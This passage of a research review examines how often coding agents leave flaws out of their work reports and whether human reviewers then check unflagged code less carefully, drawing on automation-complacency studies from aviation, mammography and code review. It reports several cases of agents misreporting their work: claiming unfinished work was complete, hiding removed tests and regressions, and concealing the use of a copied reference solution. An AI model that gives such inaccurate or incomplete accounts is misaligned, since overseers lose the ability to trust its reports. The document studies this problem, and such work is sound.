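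When the researchers required agents to hand work to subagents, the agents covered more files. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap.

These rates should not be applied to everyday coding. Smyth and colleagues used large file sets with scattered evidence partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The agents were also reviewing existing files, not reporting on code they had written. The benchmark does show that an agent can omit plainly available facts about its own work even when nobody pushes it to hide them.

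### Reports from real sessions

Three studies examine what coding agents wrote to developers during ordinary work. All three use SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers recorded in their own repositories, so any agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate samples would be.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agent's final report with the log of its actions in 5,851 sessions and found that the reports mentioned 9.4% of those actions. A language model given only the report recovered roughly a fifth of the types of action.

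This is weak evidence about flaws, because the headline figure mostly reflects how short the summaries are. An action here is a step such as opening a file or running a command, and no reviewer wants a list of every file the agent opened. The method also matched each claim in a report to at most one action. The median report had four claims and the median session had 59 actions, so a median report could cover at most about 7% of a median session.

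Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, but their method failed its validation check. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported the claims that simple rules could not match. The researchers coded 99 of these claims by hand, and their labels matched the model's only 56% of the time (kappa 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's count of unsupported claims. They keep the 9.4% figure because, they argue, the model's leniency could only have made it too high.

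They also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of its actions (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure is crude, with about four claims per report. But this result may matter more to reviewers than the previous one, because a change of plan often means that something did not work, and a report that resembles the original plan is likely to leave that out.

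Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked the claims in 435 sampled reports by hand. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 had three or more.

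The team sorted 339 such claims from a different set of cases, in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had conceded the point. Overstated success accounted for 69.3%. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had pushed the result to a different branch from the one the pull request used. Another converted one form to a dropdown and reported that all changes were in place, although separate controls on the same page still used text boxes. Both agents had done real work, so a reviewer who looked for signs of effort would have found plenty. The breakdown leaves out flaws that no user noticed.

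The 37% figure cannot be used as 1 − s either. It includes wrong counts and faulty explanations, which may not affect the code. It also excludes reports that omit a flaw in the code but make only accurate claims, because those count as faithful.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports far lower numbers from the research organisation Transluce. A language model graded about 8,600 sessions for "overselling", which includes calling unfinished work done and concealing errors. Some sessions came from SWE-chat and others from Transluce's own work. The model found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's.

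The gap between 37% and 1.8% comes largely from what each study counted. Yang and colleagues counted any claim that the records did not support. Transluce counted a session only if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to production, and it tuned its grader to avoid false alarms. Flagrant overstatements are therefore rare, but small ones are common and may still matter to a reviewer, because an agent can overlook a missing permission check without any flagrant misconduct. The difference between Transluce's sessions and everyone else's also suggests that a rate measured on one group of developers may not hold for another, though Zhang warns that the data do not support comparisons between models.

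### Four reasons for silence

An agent may leave a flaw out of its report because it did not know about the flaw, did not look for it, was not asked about it, or chose not to mention it. The distinction matters because honesty can only help with flaws that the agent has noticed. If it notices a share k of its flaws and reports a share h of those, then

s = k × h

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent notices half of its flaws. If it reported 95% of those instead of 35%, roughly the change in honest summaries between Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 on Anthropic's test, s would rise from about 0.17 to 0.48. If 30% of changes have flaws, the chance that a change has a flaw when the agent reports none would fall from 26% to 18%. Reporting every flaw it notices would lower that chance by less than one more percentage point, and any further reduction would require the agent to notice more of its flaws.

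There is good evidence that agents often do not know their code contains errors. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When asked whether a finished implementation was correct, models were right 53% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that passed an isolated startup test in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should now start normally, but the test had used a stand-in for the real service, and the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

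Other flaws go unmentioned because the agent never examined the relevant code or case. OverclaimBench separates this from a failure to recognise a defect. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Their misses therefore came largely from files and lines they had skipped. Anthropic describes a similar lapse by Claude Mythos 5. A user asked the model to search a collection of documents exhaustively, but it made one search, reported that no relevant papers existed and stopped with 2.43 million tokens of its allowance unused.

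An agent that has not checked its code can still say so, because it has a record of what it opened and ran. *AgentSWE* found that four of six unsupported reports on newly built agents were assurances about code that had never run in its final form. The agent may not know whether such code works, but it can tell from its log that it has not run the final version.

Agents leave some information out of their reports simply because nobody asked for it. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 37 programming tasks, paused them at several points and asked a copy of each agent what had failed, what it had decided and what risks remained. The copies answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A language model given only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly, while the same model given the full record answered 92.7% correctly.

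The gap also appeared on questions that two other models both rated as useful to a supervisor, where the score was 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. In one task on Django, a widely used web framework, the agent had worked out that some sites could crash with a server error if a user changed their password and then returned on another device, but it did not convey this in its progress reports. More often, the report mentioned the matter but gave too little detail. Human annotators put 55% to 59% of the lost information in that category, and adding a bare mention to a report did not help the reader answer.

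Xu and colleagues tested language models rather than people as readers, and kept only questions that the full record could at least partly answer. The 93.6% therefore measures how well agents can recount a session and does not cover flaws that never surfaced in it. Compared with Cuadron and Gupta's 53%, it suggests that agents are much better at recalling what they did than at judging whether the result is correct. Reviewers can probably expect a better answer to "which cases did you not test?" than to "is this right?".

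The wording of the task can also narrow what a model reports. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four language models on 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for every significant finding, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. They never mentioned it when told to report only the nodule. These were older models working on medical text, and the dangerous finding was easy to see, unlike many bugs. But a request to "let customers download their old invoices" is similarly narrow, and an agent could notice a weakness in the access rules and treat it as outside the job.

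In the remaining cases, the agent had the information and an obvious occasion to report it, but left it out. Zhang gives an example in which an agent updating a set of tests noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing one, then wrote in its summary, with a tick, that the tests had been converted. *AgentSWE* describes a model that recorded four regressions in the version it was about to deliver and omitted all four from its report. Anthropic found a training session in which Mythos 5 copied from a reference solution it had come across in the project's history. Nothing in the task forbade this, but the final report presented a clean result and did not mention the solution.

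"Chose" should be read with some care here, because a record can show that the information was available to the model and missing from the report, but not that the model meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, which produced a phrase about making the work look like good engineering practice. The company warns that the tool can invent things, so the phrase is at most a hint of the model's intent.

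Smyth and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to leave gaps out of their reports. If graders see only the final report, they may score one that admits a gap lower than one that claims to be complete. Smyth and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Fable 5's low rate on Anthropic's summary test suggests that training can do better, at least when the failure is easy to see. Confessions are another attempt to solve the problem, but they also contain errors.

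If such training succeeds, a growing share of undisclosed flaws will be ones the agent never noticed. Many of these will have passed the agent's tests and will look plausible, so they are probably harder than average for a human to find. The situation would then be closer to the second worked case, in which the agent reports flaws that reviewers would mostly have caught anyway, and a modest loss of vigilance on the rest is enough to do harm. The exceptions are facts that only the agent is likely to have, such as the Django crash or an untested path. Disclosing those could help reviewers catch flaws that few of them would find on their own.

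## Whether people look less carefully when a warning system is silent

How much a reviewer can reasonably relax when checking code the agent hasn't flagged depends on the agent, and experiments can show whether people relax more than is reasonable. Most of this research concerns alarms and medical images rather than code, but as in code review, a person looks for problems alongside a system that points out some and misses others.

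### Alarms that miss failures

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone. Between targets, the pilots searched the ground for camouflaged objects and watched gauges for system failures. Some pilots had no alarm, some had an alarm that announced all ten failures, and the rest had a faulty alarm that either missed three failures and gave one false alarm or missed one failure and gave three false alarms. The researchers told the pilots with faulty alarms which kind of error to expect.

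| Alarm | Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | Ground objects found in quiet periods | Failures detected in busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 89% | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 82% | 100% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 61% | 58% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 75% | 42% |

Pilots with a perfect alarm looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots with no alarm, which was sensible because the alarm never missed a failure. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alarm. An alarm's silence therefore doesn't always make people careless, because those who expect it to miss failures can become more watchful.

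Although they looked more, they detected 58% of failures in busy periods, while pilots without an alarm detected 92%. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so these percentages are based on few events. But they are a reason to be cautious about studies that measure vigilance by time spent, because a reviewer could spend longer on a change and still find fewer of its faults.

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) found a similar division in two drone experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Misses were associated with worse performance on the participants' other tasks, presumably because they were checking the gauges themselves. False alarms were associated with worse performance on the failures the alarm was supposed to announce.

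A follow-up, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), used much less reliable alarms. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while checking a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, 40 of which contained a failure. One version of the alarm announced only eight of those failures. Students with this alarm wrongly accepted its silence on just 5% of the failures it missed. They also reported a failure in 18% of the trials in which the alarm was correctly silent.

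This is good evidence that people can avoid relying on silence, but the conditions made it easy. The researchers told the students that the alarm would miss failures, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether their answer was correct, and the alarm missed up to 32 failures in 40 minutes. A code reviewer may not learn of an undisclosed flaw until months after approving the change, if ever, and by then may not remember what the agent's report said.

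Another version of the alarm gave 32 false alarms but never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet in quiet periods they controlled the joystick worse than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. They also took longer to respond to genuine alarms (1.69 seconds compared with 0.41). Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they may lower trust in the whole system, including its silence.

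If that holds for code, an agent that often reported imaginary flaws would waste reviewers' time but might also keep them suspicious of the code it didn't mention. Agents seem to report imaginary flaws rarely, so reviewers would have little such reason to doubt an agent's silence.

### Too little reliance and too much

Many experiments find that people trust warning systems less than they should. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies show people doing more of the task themselves than makes sense, and people and systems together have often performed worse than the system alone. In two laboratory experiments by Douer and Meyer, people who were poor at a classification task underused an aid that was much better at it. Participants in the driving study *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* ignored warning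 cues whether their reliability was high or low.

These results suggest that people don't always defer to a good system. But Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people become complacent when other work competes for their attention. A reviewer who would otherwise distrust an agent's silence might therefore accept it when busy.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. Telling a programmer who is short of time to "review carefully" is therefore unlikely to be enough.

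The studies reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that complacency is also more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when the system does not explain its behaviour. One of these studies found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand. The student pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures also did worse in busy periods than those with no alarm.

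The point about explanation is hard to apply to coding agents. An alarm only sounds or stays silent, while an agent can describe what it did and why something may be wrong, which may help a reviewer understand when to trust its warnings. But the agent usually gives no explanation for the code it leaves out of its report.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Some evidence comes from professionals reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, in conditions close to their normal work. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The marks are meant to help readers find abnormalities, but the absence of a mark is not meant as a diagnosis.

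Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers the films of 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer. The researchers deliberately chose many cancers that the software had missed. The software had placed no marks on nine of the cancer cases and had marked only the wrong areas on another 11. When the readers missed far more cancers than expected, the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without the software's output, to see whether the cases were simply hard.

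| Type of case | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with and without the aid differed most on cancers that had no marks. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. When these were excluded, readers with the aid recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%. Readers with the aid were better at recognising unmarked healthy cases, as one would expect if they took the absence of marks as a sign of health.

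The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the aid also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that part of the gap may reflect differences between the groups. Once the invisible cancers are removed, the result for unmarked cancers rests on five cases.

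Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or they may have seen an abnormality and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues could not tell which, and the percentages fit both explanations. Reliance on silence is about 0.46 on the threshold measure that Wiczorek and colleagues devised, excluding the invisible cancers. The ability to tell cancers from healthy films drops only slightly, from 1.28 to 1.12, which suggests that readers dismissed abnormalities they had seen. But if readers with the unaided group's skill had skipped 39% of the unmarked films, they would have recalled 33% of the cancers and 7% of the healthy patients, almost the same as the aided readers (33% and 6%).

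Both could happen in code review. The reviewer of the invoice change never opened the file with the missing permission check. Another reviewer might open it, notice that nothing checks who owns the invoice, and assume, because the agent reported no problem, that it handled the check elsewhere.

The readers' reliance on the software may have been reasonable when they formed the habit. They had all used it in an earlier trial, in which each set of 60 patients included one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. The new set had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases, so the absence of marks was a weaker sign of health than before. Some readers do not seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful.

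This may be the most relevant part of the study for people who work with coding agents. A programmer could learn that an agent's reports are dependable on routine changes, then keep trusting them when the agent moves to unfamiliar work and discloses a smaller share of the flaws in its code, since the reports would look much the same.

The earlier trial had found no significant effect of the software on how many cancers readers recalled or how many healthy patients they recalled by mistake. An average over all cases can hide harm on the cases the software misses, especially if the software helps on others.

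### Newer AI in breast screening

A recent eye-tracking study suggests that mammogram readers look less when AI misses a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham found that false-negative suggestions lowered readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, by 32 percentage points, and that readers fixated less on the images. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same study of ten readers from the British screening programme. Their median experience was 14 years, so inexperience does not explain the drop well.

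Looking at less of an image doesn't necessarily make people less accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. According to the abstract reproduced on cancer.fr, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without it, while the time they spent on the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Total reading time hardly changed. The radiologists had moved their attention towards suspicious areas, which helps when the AI finds the cancer but makes a cancer it misses harder to detect.

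Individual readers can also respond very differently. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without marks that they believed came from an AI. On 12 X-rays, a lesion went unmarked and nothing else was marked. One radiologist detected 66.7% of these lesions in the session without marks but only 16.7% in the session with them. This radiologist also read fastest and followed the marks most often. The other two did better in the session with marks. With three people and 12 cases, this only weakly suggests that an average may hide a few reviewers who rely heavily on silence.

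Experience appears to reduce the influence of bad advice but not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggested ratings for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the suggestions were explicit wrong answers, the results are stronger evidence about how easily people follow a system than about how they interpret its silence.

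Some breast-screening readers are more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from AI rather than a human. The AI detected cancers as well as humans did but raised more false alarms, so many of the errors that second readers corrected were probably false alarms. People who are sceptical of an AI's warnings are not necessarily sceptical when it gives no warning.

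The largest study shows how people can check less while the overall result improves. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany's screening programme. The AI tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal", an explicit assurance and therefore a stronger signal than silence. It also raised an alert when a radiologist had judged an examination clear that the AI found highly suspicious.

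Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Part of this difference surely reflects easier images, and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI. But the number of cancers found is also consistent with less careful checking. Radiologists using AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal. When neither radiologist used the AI viewer, and so neither saw the tags, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had tagged normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36.

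The shortfall of roughly 16 cancers is small compared with the 204 cancers that radiologists found after an alert made them reconsider. After adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI. The study was not randomised, radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some authors worked for the company that makes it. The figures also leave out cancers missed at screening, which will emerge only with longer follow-up.

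The trade-off might be less favourable for code. In the group without AI, radiologists found about two cancers in every 10,000 examinations that the AI classified as normal. If 10% of an agent's changes have a flaw and it discloses 60% of those flaws, about 400 of every 10,000 changes with no reported flaw would still have one. Halving the time spent reviewing those changes would be much riskier.

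### When the remaining flaws are rare

People also miss things because they rarely encounter them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when a tool appeared in one image in ten and 30% when it appeared in one in a hundred. People gave up sooner when tools were rare, often in less time than it typically took to find one.

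Something similar might happen in code review, though this is an inference from image searches. If an agent discloses most of the flaws in its code and somebody fixes them, the remaining flaws are rarer. The reviewer then finds fewer by searching and may start to give up sooner. This could happen even if the reviewer draws no conclusion from the agent's silence.

As a rough calculation, suppose 100 of 1,000 functions have a flaw and the agent discloses 90 of them. Ten flaws remain among the other 910 functions, about 1%. If the miss rates from the tool search applied to code, a reviewer would miss 30% of these ten flaws instead of 16%, or about one and a half more. Without the agent's report, the same reviewer would have missed about 14 of the 90 disclosed flaws. Rarity alone would therefore cancel only a small part of the benefit of disclosure.

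It is unclear whether a disclosed flaw counts as a rare target. A reviewer who confirms several disclosed flaws still sees faulty code regularly, and so might keep expecting to find more. Reading code also involves working out what it does, and a missing permission check has no shape to look for. The miss rates for tools are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect in code. It is more plausible that the effect would run in the same direction, and Alberdi and colleagues found some indications that mammogram readers adjust their behaviour to how many cancers they expect.

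### What people infer from missing information

An alarm's silence is fairly easy to interpret because the system monitors the same gauge all the time. When an agent's report doesn't mention a piece of code, the reader has to guess whether the agent checked it at all. Research on news labels deals with a similar ambiguity.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested the effect of putting warnings on some false headlines but not others. In one experiment, people who saw no warnings said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. People who saw warnings on some false headlines said they would consider sharing 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without one. Some people apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that someone had checked the headline and found it true.

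A third group saw warnings on some false headlines and "true" labels on some true ones. This group would have shared 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines, slightly fewer than the group with no labels. When some headlines were labelled "true", the lack of a label no longer suggested that a headline was true.

This headline experiment comes closest to testing the fear that error disclosures make the rest of an agent's code look clean. Its result differs from that of the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues, where answers without a hedge became no more persuasive. A fact-checker's warning implies that somebody has been checking, whereas the hedges in that experiment appeared at random. An agent's error disclosures are probably more like the fact-checks, since they result from some examination. But people judged the headlines quickly and had no responsibility for the consequences, while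 a reviewer can run the code and may have to repair it later.

Economists have an argument for reading silence the opposite way. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. A seller may withhold this information but cannot lie about it.

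Suppose product quality runs from 1 to 5. A seller with a 5 will reveal it, because buyers would otherwise assume something lower. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 also gains by revealing it. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2, until only sellers with the worst product stay silent. Buyers should therefore treat silence as a sign of low quality.

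*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more for higher guesses, and the second for more accurate ones. First players tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, but many second players were not suspicious enough of withheld numbers and guessed too high, unless they had repeated feedback on how their guesses compared with the truth.

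The argument needs some adjustment to apply to code, because the seller reveals good news, whereas an error disclosure is bad news about the agent's work. Evidence that the code works is a closer parallel. For example, an agent could test whether one customer can open another's invoice and show the result. If its report contains no such test, a sceptical reviewer should assume that the agent did not run one. A reviewer who makes the mistake seen in the game would treat the missing test as neutral, or even as a sign that permissions were not a concern.

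Grossman and Milgrom also assume that the seller knows the product's quality and that buyers know the seller knows it. An agent often has not noticed the flaws in its code, so its silence about them isn't necessarily concealment. But it has a record of what it ran, so a reviewer has more reason to be suspicious when it doesn't mention a test than when it doesn't mention a bug. To learn this from experience, a reviewer would need repeated feedback like the players received, and would get it from an undisclosed flaw only if someone eventually found the flaw and traced it back to the report.

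## Whether marking some flaws in code hides the others

People can miss a problem on a gauge or a mammogram because an automated system didn't flag it, but code reviewers have other ways to find flaws, including tests and running the program. The most direct experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same AI-written change, one with the agent's error disclosures and one without, then count how many of the flaws the disclosures left out each group found. A limited search up to December 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist.

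In the closest studies, people learned of some flaws in code from sources such as a colleague's comment, a separate AI's review, or highlighting in the code. These sources differ from an AI's disclosure of its own errors in who marks the flaws and in what a reviewer could reasonably infer about the unmarked code.

### A colleague's comment about one bug

In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli asked 85 developers to review a short Java change containing three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. Most of the developers were working programmers, and 73% had at least three years of professional experience. About half, chosen at random, saw a comment that appeared to come from an earlier reviewer and pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers then counted how many developers found each of the other two bugs.

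The study used two code changes. In one, the comment warned of a crash that would occur if another part of the program passed in a missing value (a null). Reviewers rarely look for this fault because they expect the calling code to prevent it. In the other, the comment was about an unusual input (a corner case) for which the code returned the wrong answer.

| Subject of the comment | Bug left to find | Found by reviewers who saw the comment | Found by reviewers who did not |
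|---|---|---|---|
| Null value | Another null bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null value | Corner-case bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Another corner-case bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Null bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about a null value made reviewers far more likely to find the other null bug. No other difference in the table was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments can remind reviewers of bugs they would not otherwise consider. An agent's note that invoice dates follow London time might prompt a reviewer to look for other date bugs, but it would not remind them to check permissions.

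In both changes, reviewers who saw a comment found fewer bugs of the other kind, 63% overall compared with 71% for those who saw none. With so few reviewers, the true effect could range from a fall of almost 30 percentage points to a rise of about 10. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger experiment would probably have found only a trivial effect. That is plausible for the corner-case comment, where the gap was five points. But the null comment came with a drop from 82% to 67%, which would matter to a software team if it were real.

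Even then, the comment would have left reviewers aware of more bugs overall. Reviewers who saw the null comment knew about 2.3 of the three bugs on average, including the one it marked. Those who did not see it would have known about 1.1, assuming they found the marked bug as rarely as the other null bug. The same calculation for the corner-case comment gives about 2.0 bugs with the comment and 1.3 without it.

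Reviewers who missed the corner-case bug in the change with the null comment gave similar reasons whether or not they had seen the comment. Some had forgotten to try that input, and others had wrongly assumed that the tests supplied with the change covered all such cases. A coding agent usually supplies tests too, so a reviewer may assume the rest of the code is correct because the tests pass, as well as because the agent's report mentions no other flaws.

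This experiment mainly tests whether knowing about one bug narrows the search for others. It can't show much about whether reviewers assume that code without comments is sound, because a colleague who leaves a single comment hasn't implied that the rest of the change is fine. The developers also knew they were supposed to find as many bugs as possible, which probably made them more alert than they would be in an ordinary review.

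### An AI's review as a starting point

An automated review covers a whole program, so a reader has more reason to think that anything it doesn't mention is fine. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with professional experience reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 issues across 12 programs, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors.

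The developers wrote some reviews from scratch. For others, they started from a review by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. For the rest, they started from a complete review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written these reviews but presented them as automatically generated. The analysis covered 24 reviews of each type.

| | From scratch | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
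|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the supplied review (mean) | none supplied | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review (mean) | none supplied | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
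| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's review identified 42% of the planted issues. Reviewers who started from it finished with 50%, the same as those who started without a review. Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's review biased these reviewers and that they barely looked beyond it.

The earlier calculation of disclosure's effect helps to show how strong this evidence is. If reviewers kept all of ChatGPT's correct comments, they found only about 14% of the planted issues it had missed, a rough estimate because it combines a mean with a median. Without help, reviewers found half of all the planted issues. If the issues ChatGPT missed were no harder than the others, the reviewers' catch rate on them fell from 50% to about 14%, which is just enough to cancel the benefit of ChatGPT's review.

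But ChatGPT may have found the easy issues. If unaided reviewers would have caught all of those, they would have found only about 14% of the rest, as the reviewers who saw ChatGPT's review did. That would mean the review did not reduce vigilance. The truth is probably between these extremes. The sample was also small. In the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT's review barely changed the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error is wide enough to include halving or doubling them.

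Tufano and colleagues also looked at where reviewers commented. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's help as without it, but the reviews written from scratch together covered a wider range of lines. The researchers infer that people focused on the places ChatGPT had pointed out. But everyone who reviewed a given program with ChatGPT's help received the same comments and kept most of them, so their reviews would have overlapped to some extent however hard they searched. Comments also don't show which other lines a reviewer read.

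The complete reviews provide some evidence that marking flaws does not narrow a reviewer's search. Reviewers who received one still added 5.6 issues of their own on average. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted, leaving about 5.7. Listing the planted flaws therefore did not noticeably reduce the number of other issues that people reported. Reviewers given the list may have needed more time, since they took 15 minutes longer on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. A reviewer with other changes waiting might not spend the extra time.

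People given the complete review also ended up with twice the usual share of planted issues but felt hardly more confident. Their confidence would probably have risen more if they had taken the review as a sign that the rest of the program was sound. They had little basis for inferring this, though, because they were new to the tool and had no record of its accuracy.

ChatGPT's comments were often about minor issues. Two outside developers rated the seriousness of issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra issues averaged 1.6. In one case, ChatGPT called a method's logic sound and suggested more comments to explain it, but missed a serious bug in which a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. The ratings are subjective and the two developers agreed only loosely, but the ratings suggest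 that an automated review can lengthen a final report without exposing more of the serious flaws.

Pointing out a flaw can also change the order in which a reviewer reads the code. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, described by Tufano and colleagues, 106 practitioners and students reviewed changes with the files in different orders. Reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came early. After a disclosure about dates, a reviewer would probably read the date function first and the file that fetches invoices later, when they are more likely to miss something.

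### What followed the experiment

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect code themselves before they see an automated review, but developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that presented an AI's review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred to start with the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment concerned developers' preferences, and a reviewer might prefer to have the AI's review first because it leaves less to search for.

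*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared review comments from ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 Turbo, with those of human reviewers. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful problems. Using both could therefore improve a review, but a person who looked only at the places ChatGPT flagged would miss most of the issues human reviewers raise. Newer models would probably do better, and the researchers were still planning controlled experiments on people and AI reviewing together.

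*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cites the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. It also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at one company. Developers there acted on many automated comments but also received some faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

There are now plentiful records of how developers respond to AI comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), for example, examines 54,713 review comments by three coding agents across 341 Python projects to find out which comments developers addressed and why they left others unresolved. This measures compliance. Measuring reliance on silence would require a list of the flaws that no comment mentioned, which GitHub does not keep.

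### Highlights on an AI's own code

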